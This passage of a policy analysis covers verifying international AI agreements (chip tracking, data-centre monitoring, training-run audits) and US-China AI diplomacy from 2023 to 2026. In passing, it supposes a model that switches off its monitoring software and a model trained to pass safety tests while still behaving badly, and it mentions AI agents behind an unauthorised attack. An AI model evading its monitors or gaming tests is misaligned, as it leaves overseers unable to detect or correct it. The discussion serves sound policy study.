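Some technologies make this kind of compromise much harder. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone". Its civilian and military uses look alike, so a brief inspection reveals too little, but AI is part of so many military and commercial systems that a thorough inspection reveals too much. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the host's tanks and aircraft, while one examining an AI model might need to see its algorithms, training data and planned uses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

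One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognise. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" and agree to give AI in weapons its own hardware, isolated networks or a technical mark. Earlier choices about rockets had a similar effect. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened silos and left the space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

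Marks like these could help states limit autonomous drones, but they would do little about a civilian model that escapes its developer's control. A state could also cheat by putting an unmarked civilian model in a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe's objection to inspections is strongest when inspectors have to look inside the model. Many proposals for AI agreements rely on monitoring chips and electricity instead, which reveals less about the model but also gives weaker evidence that a state is complying.

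### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking AI chips because secret data centres seem hard to find. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training. At that rate, a training run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would take 100,000 chips about 145 days and draw some 140 megawatts, enough for a small city. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored almost as well after a far smaller run, which a thousand chips could repeat in four months with about 1.4 megawatts. Many ordinary factories use at least that much, so power use alone might not reveal the data centre.

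Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count new chips there. Chips already in use are harder to trace, and the two sides would also have to agree on what counts as an AI chip. Even a small gap in the count may be dangerous. If a country had a million chips and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 10,000 could repeat DeepSeek's training run in 12 days.

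Inspectors could estimate roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than ten milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 km from the server. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. But buyers may not want such software if they fear a remote off-switch, as Chinese officials did in summer 2025. A register precise enough to find every chip would also be a list of targets for anyone planning to sabotage a rival's AI projects.

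### Monitoring data centres

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban large-scale training but let people keep using existing models. Inspectors would continuously check how heavily each declared data centre used its chips. They could measure electricity, heat and network traffic without reading users' messages or model weights.

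The draft would also let inspectors limit the speed of connections between chips. In ordinary large-scale training, chips have to exchange a lot of data after every step, while a model answering a customer's question sends only a little text over the network. Suppose developers train a trillion-parameter model on two groups of chips, which exchange two bytes per parameter after each step. Over a connection limited to one gigabit a second, each exchange would take about four and a half hours.

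Developers may find ways around the limit. Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that groups of chips could train a language model while communicating 500 times less than usual. If this worked on the trillion-parameter model, the delay would fall to about 32 seconds per step. Training also looks more like ordinary use than it once did. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do when serving customers.

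Inspectors could lower the speed limit further, but this would also slow some permitted uses. The draft therefore calls for more research into monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that it may be very difficult to build checks that still work when highly capable AI is helping a state cheat.

### Checking a training run

An agreement might also require developers to show what they trained and on which data. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose that a developer keep a record of the training run, including copies of the model saved at different stages. An inspector can then repeat parts of the run to check whether each part turns one saved copy into the next.

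If a developer has falsified 5% of the stages, an inspector who repeats 50 stages chosen at random has a 92% chance of including at least one false stage. If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 39%. The inspector would also have to make sure that the record covered all the developer's chips, since an accurate record of one run would not reveal a secret run on other chips.

Repeating a stage requires the developer's code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. The two sides could do the work on a sealed computer that reports only whether the repeated stage matches the original, much as the missile sensor reported only whether a missile was banned. But the inspected state might fear that the computer was secretly copying the data, and the inspecting state might fear that the developer had tampered with the computer. If the two sides could find a neutral organisation they both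 trusted, it could run the computer.

Cryptographers are trying to remove the need for that trust. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. In 2023, Garg and colleagues tested such proofs on the training of logistic regression, a far simpler model than a language model. Proofs for frontier models would take vastly more computing.

In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues described methods for checking compute as early-stage, and the scientists who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter were still asking for better tools in September 2026. Governments can already count many chips and monitor cooperative data centres, but relying on these measures to catch a state determined to evade them would be risky.

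Rivals can work on better verification tools without waiting for a treaty. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but it did not take effect until 1990, after the Joint Verification Experiment had helped them agree on how to check compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists methods that will be ready in time only if research starts early.

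### Comparing four things a government might share

Suppose testers in the leading state discover that an unreleased model sometimes switches off its monitoring software, while a rival is training a similar model. The leader could send the rival an incident notice explaining what happened and which safeguard failed. It could also share the method that exposed the problem, its full test results, or the model's weights. The ratings below are illustrative and assume that the rival doesn't already have this information.

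| | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival more than the leader | Exposes other secrets | Lets the rival do harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident notice | Very unlikely | Slightly, if it hints at how the model works | Only if it names sensitive systems | Possible until the leader fixes the flaw |
| Testing method | Slightly, if developers use it to improve models | Somewhat, if it includes ways to get more out of a model | Little here, but a lot for weapons-related tests | The rival could train a model to pass the test and still behave badly |
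| Full test results | Unlikely | Somewhat, by showing which abilities are within reach | A lot, if they cover cyberattacks or weapons | Yes, if they reveal weaknesses in a model the leader uses |
| Model weights | Yes, especially if they spread further | Very much | Possibly, if the model has learned secrets | Yes, because the rival can remove safeguards and look for flaws |

The leader should also weigh the benefits of sharing. Suppose there is a 5% chance this year of an accident in the rival's country that would do the leader 100 units of harm. A notice that reduced the chance to 4% would be worth 1 unit to the leader. If the testing method would reduce it to 2%, the method is worth 3, so the leader should share it rather than just the notice unless doing so would cause the leader more than 2 units of additional harm. The weights might let the rival study the problem directly and reduce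 the chance to 1%, which is worth 4. But if they also raised the rival's chance of inflicting a defeat that would do the leader 100 units of harm by 10 percentage points, sharing them would leave the leader 6 units worse off.

The leader can often remove the most sensitive parts of what it shares. It can leave company names out of a notice, or share a test for whether a model switches off its monitors without sharing the techniques it uses to look for hacking skills. It might delay a notice until it has fixed its own model, but the rival could have an accident in the meantime. There is much less room for compromise with model weights, because the leader can't get them back or control what the rival does with them. If the model is already open-weight, however, the rival can download it.

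Sharing full test results could reassure a rival that the leader's model is less dangerous than the rival fears, but the rival may suspect that the leader left out the worst results. It would be more confident if it could run the tests itself, which would require access to the model. Karl Mueller, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that openness and shared technology can make a rival less suspicious but better able to attack.

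Incident notices are therefore the easiest thing to share first, and the United States and China could send them through the channel they announced in September 2026. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, so a leading state could share more detail with a rival that sends useful notices in return. But if an accident would spread across the border, the leading state still has reason to warn a rival that has never sent a notice.

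## What governments have done, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incident notices almost three years after they first signed the same statement on the dangers of AI. In between, each tried to keep its technology from the other while staying open to some discussion of accidents. Most of what they agreed on required little of them, and the only evidence for some of it is one side's account.

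### From Bletchley to Lima

Britain invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although some British politicians objected. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that governments should work together to identify the risks. The declaration set no limits and provided for no inspections. Ministers signed a further statement in Seoul the following May, but China did not sign it.

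Later in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to hold government talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. China sent officials from its foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, and the agencies responsible for science, planning, industry and the internet.

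Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans were technical experts and the Chinese were political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to see the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions.

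Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results modest. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The promise was easy to make because neither president wanted to hand that decision to a machine, and they agreed on no way to check it. The Geneva channel lapsed when Trump took office, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed.

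### The safety institutes

Allies went further. Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and in April 2024 they agreed to run at least one joint test. In May 2024 a group of governments decided to link such institutes in a network, whose members include Japan, France, Canada, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union. In July 2025 the members held a joint exercise on how to evaluate AI agents, focusing on cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. China, which was not a founding member, launched its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025.

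By then the British and American governments were moving away from the word "safety". In February 2025 China signed the final statement of the AI summit in Paris, but Britain and the United States did not. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance said that governments should put growth first. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose duties include protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The American body changed its name again in October 2026, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

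The technical work continued under the new names. AISI's best-known cyber tests all came after it became a security institute. But CAISI also measures how far Chinese models trail American ones, which gives Chinese developers a reason not to help it and will make it harder for CAISI to act as a partner in safety.

### China's case

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China asserts that every country has an equal right to develop AI and opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, supported by the United States, on helping poorer countries build up their AI. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai.

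These proposals suit China's position. It can't buy the best chips, so it would gain from any norm against withholding them, and it has cheap open-weight models to offer countries that want help. Countries with no frontier AI may still find the proposals attractive, but the Trump administration does not. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

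Chinese officials usually mention safety and development together. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance. In September the ministry called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

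Neither statement leaves much room for a slowdown. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, more bluntly dismissed Amodei's plan for a slower pace as a defence of American hegemony. A newspaper can't commit the government, but the objection makes sense for a country in second place, because China might never catch up if both sides slowed down while the chip controls stayed in force.

### The May summit in Beijing

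In April 2026 the White House accused China of copying American models by distillation on an industrial scale, according to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026). Trump visited Beijing three weeks later. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase the Chinese also used. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, argues that the two governments meant different things by the phrase, and that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

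Answering a question on 19 May, Guo said that the presidents had also agreed to hold government talks on AI. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists described the promise of the new channels as uncertain. The talks had not begun by early September. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote at that time in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that it was remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue, even as incidents involving frontier AI became more common.

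### The September agreement

The United States and China finally discussed AI on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* had described the planned meeting as the first AI dialogue under Trump, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the US side. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) confirms that the teams discussed AI during wider trade consultations. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Bessent focused on the incident channel.

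On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China on the risks and benefits of AI, due to meet next by November. It also announced a channel for reporting incidents. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but China said only that it valued Washington's use of it. Both governments confirmed the channel, so the disagreement over the name matters little. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

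They did not say which incidents would require a notice or what it would contain. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would clearly have met Triolo's test, but perhaps not Chan's. Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. OpenAI said it took about a week to discover that its agents were behind the July attack, so it could not have told the government before then.

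The receiving government must also believe the notice. Suppose a Chinese power company finds an American AI agent in its network, and Chinese officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect the United States to report every accident, but also to pass off half of its attacks as accidents. A notice then raises their estimate of the chance of an accident from a half to two-thirds. If they expected the United States to disguise every attack as an accident, the notice would not change their estimate. A notice would be more convincing if it came with something an attacker would be reluctant to hand over, such as the agent's records or a way to shut it down, but these might reveal how the agent works.

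### Bessent's speech and the chip rule

On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange was still only a plan. Bucknall and colleagues considered evaluations one of the harder things for rivals to share, but "best practices" could mean fairly safe information, such as how long to test a model and who may approve its release.

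Six days later the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. The department says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it to write the rule, so the cabinet member in charge of the AI dialogue also helped bring about the restriction.

Earlier controls covered chip sales, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will give a company from China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. Linked data centres count as one. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later takes on such a customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced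 AI Chips* (2026) stresses that this is not a ban, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that officials will judge applications case by case.

The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 750 of them could repeat DeepSeek V3.2's training run in a little over five months, but a run of Grok 4's estimated size would take more than 50 years. The rule should therefore stop a Chinese company from renting enough chips in one place for the largest training runs without a licence, but not from renting enough for smaller ones. A company might also spread its work over several unlinked data centres, though that would make training harder.

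The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because the department thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. American companies are exempt if they report regularly. In the same document the department formally cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of country tiers that the government had never enforced.

Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* notes that the restrictions followed questions about whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it obeys the law. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

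### Selling the H200

The United States continued to let China buy a fairly powerful chip, Nvidia's H200. In January 2026, a month after Trump agreed to its sale, the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case. Nvidia's newer chips remained off limits. On 20 November 2026 Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, but that there had been few Chinese orders. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips.

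That same day Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. He also said China would make its own chips if America refused to sell them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). But Bessent thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he was right, China can't quickly replace the H200, and selling it helps China considerably.

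Under Grieco's formula, whether the United States should sell depends partly on how much computing power China could make itself. Suppose a shipment is worth 2 to the United States in revenue and 6 to China in extra computing power. At *k* = 1, its net value to the United States is 2 − (6 − 2) = −2, so the United States should refuse. If China could make half of that computing power itself, the shipment would add only 3. Its net value would then be 2 − (3 − 2) = 1, and the United States should sell.

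Officials also disagreed. According to KJZZ, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling chips to China and Bessent was more cautious, though Bessent played down the difference. Relative-gains theory treats a state as having a single *k*, but a commerce department and a treasury can have different ones, and policy may change depending on which of them the president listens to.

### The Shenzhen meeting

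Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule was due to take effect. Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI should always remain under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's report did not mention specific limits on military systems.

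| | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Safeguards (November) | "Joint guardrails", without details | More communication and coordination on safety risks |
| Military AI (November) | A human must be involved in any major military operation | AI must remain under human control |

The two accounts of the military understanding are compatible, but only Bessent has given the stricter one. If China did agree to the stricter version, the understanding goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not said how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. They would have to decide what counts as a major operation, and whether a commander must approve every strike or only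 the plan. An officer who approves a list of 1,000 targets chosen by software is involved in the operation, but may have examined very few of the targets.

Armies will find it easiest to keep a promise of human control when they are not in a hurry. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on its advice. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether a person made a decision or merely approved what the AI recommended, so each side might suspect the other of cheating in a crisis, when the promise matters most.

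In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He still had that aim when he announced the "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November, where he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent argued that staying ahead was itself a safety measure, because American laboratories needed their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, concluded that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

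### Has the dialogue met?

The teams met at least once, in September. The White House's phrase "next meeting by November" suggests that it counted those talks as the start of the dialogue. Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen, but as of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced a threshold for incident notices, any exchange of testing practices, or a working session where specialists compare their methods. They could have exchanged something privately.

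The two countries have made more visible progress on trade. Officials on the Board of Trade, which the presidents agreed to create at the May summit, met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that the board's farm group then held two days of talks in Beijing. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told The Straits Times that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chips. But the governments had not set a date for the tariff cuts they had negotiated.

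The next chance for Trump and Xi to add anything is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump expected Xi to come. On 4 December, Trump said only that China would be represented in some way, according to myportal.gr's *Τραμπ*. Trade may take up much of the summit, because the tariff truce expires on 10 January.

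### A limit or a start

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation on AI difficult. He still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times (*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*) that the Shenzhen summit would not change America's basic choice to compete.

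Others think small steps could lead to larger ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal was for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. A Chinese scholar quoted by aisafetychina called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested exchanges on safety testing, exercises based on possible accidents, and talks about terminology. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that the two governments get into the habit of talking before they need to.

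Nearly everyone in both groups expects modest results for now, and they disagree mostly about what comes next. If the governments agreed on a threshold for notices, McGuire would presumably expect little more, while Sisson would see a base for further agreements. The dialogue could also end with a change of president, as the Geneva talks did. It depends heavily on Bessent, whom a new president could replace.

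Brookings lists several questions the governments still have to settle, including whether the dialogue should cover chip controls and China's access to American models. If China insists on discussing chips and the United States refuses, the safety talks could stall over an issue that has little to do with accidents. Keeping chips out of the safety talks would avoid that risk, but China would then have less reason to attend.

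### How well relative gains explain the record

If governments worry about relative gains, they can be expected to share things that help both sides about equally and withhold things that help the rival more. Much of what they did from 2023 to 2026 fits this pattern.

| | What had happened by early December 2026 | Does it fit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident notices | Both governments agreed on a channel | Yes. Both avoid accidents and neither has to reveal much. |
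| Testing practices | Bessent expected an exchange | Partly. It depends on how much detail they share. |
| Nvidia's best chips | The United States withheld them | Yes. They would help China catch up. |
| H200 chips | The United States licensed sales, and China ordered few | Not easily, on either side |
| Open-weight models | Chinese developers published them for anyone to use | Not easily |

The H200 is the clearest exception. A government that thinks the winner of the AI race wins everything should not sell its rival a chip that speeds up the rival's research. Revenue, pressure from industry and Trump's belief that China would make its own chips anyway could all explain the US decision to allow sales. China's lack of interest is just as odd, since the chips would help it catch up. Its leaders may have worried less about the present gap than about relying on chips the United States could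 later withhold, and so accepted slower progress now.

China also lets its developers publish models that American companies can download and improve. This helps the United States little, because it already has better models, and it may win China customers elsewhere. It fits the theory only if we assume that Chinese leaders expect China to gain more than the United States does.

A simpler explanation also fits much of the record. Governments may agree to whatever requires little of them, without thinking much about who gains more. An incident channel requires almost nothing, and neither does a statement about human control that nobody can check. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a demanding but even-handed agreement, such as equal limits on autonomous weapons with inspections. A government that cared only about relative gains could accept it, while one that wanted to avoid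 demanding commitments would refuse. The United States and China have concluded no such agreement on AI.

Powell's version of the theory fits the evidence somewhat better, because its prediction depends on whether the rival could use its gains to do harm. The tariff cuts cover goods that both governments consider non-strategic, mostly farm products and consumer goods, worth about $30 billion in each direction. These goods do little to strengthen either army, and the trade talks have moved faster than the AI talks. But trade officials also had decades of practice, while the AI dialogue was only a few months old.

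### Allies and rivals

Cooperation on AI between allies has involved work on actual models. Britain's testers worked with Anthropic on Fable's safeguards, and members of the institutes' network ran joint tests. Cooperation between the United States and China has so far consisted mostly of statements and plans, as relative-gains theory would predict.

The theory explains less well why the United States also restricts its friends. Singapore has belonged to the network of safety institutes from the start, yet companies there, other than American ones, now need a licence to buy advanced American chips. The Commerce Department worries that someone there will pass the chips on to China. The June suspension of Anthropic's models likewise cut off allies over a weakness that anyone might have exploited. In both cases, American officials restricted a friend's access because they feared who else might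 use the technology. An ally can reduce that fear by tracking its chips and guarding its access to models, which may improve its standing in Washington more than declaring shared values again.

Trump's plans could hurt allies in another way. His 2025 AI Action Plan promised to export American AI to friendly countries, but on 20 November he said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he stops them, allies will have to rent more of their computing power from data centres in the United States, where an American order could cut them off at once.
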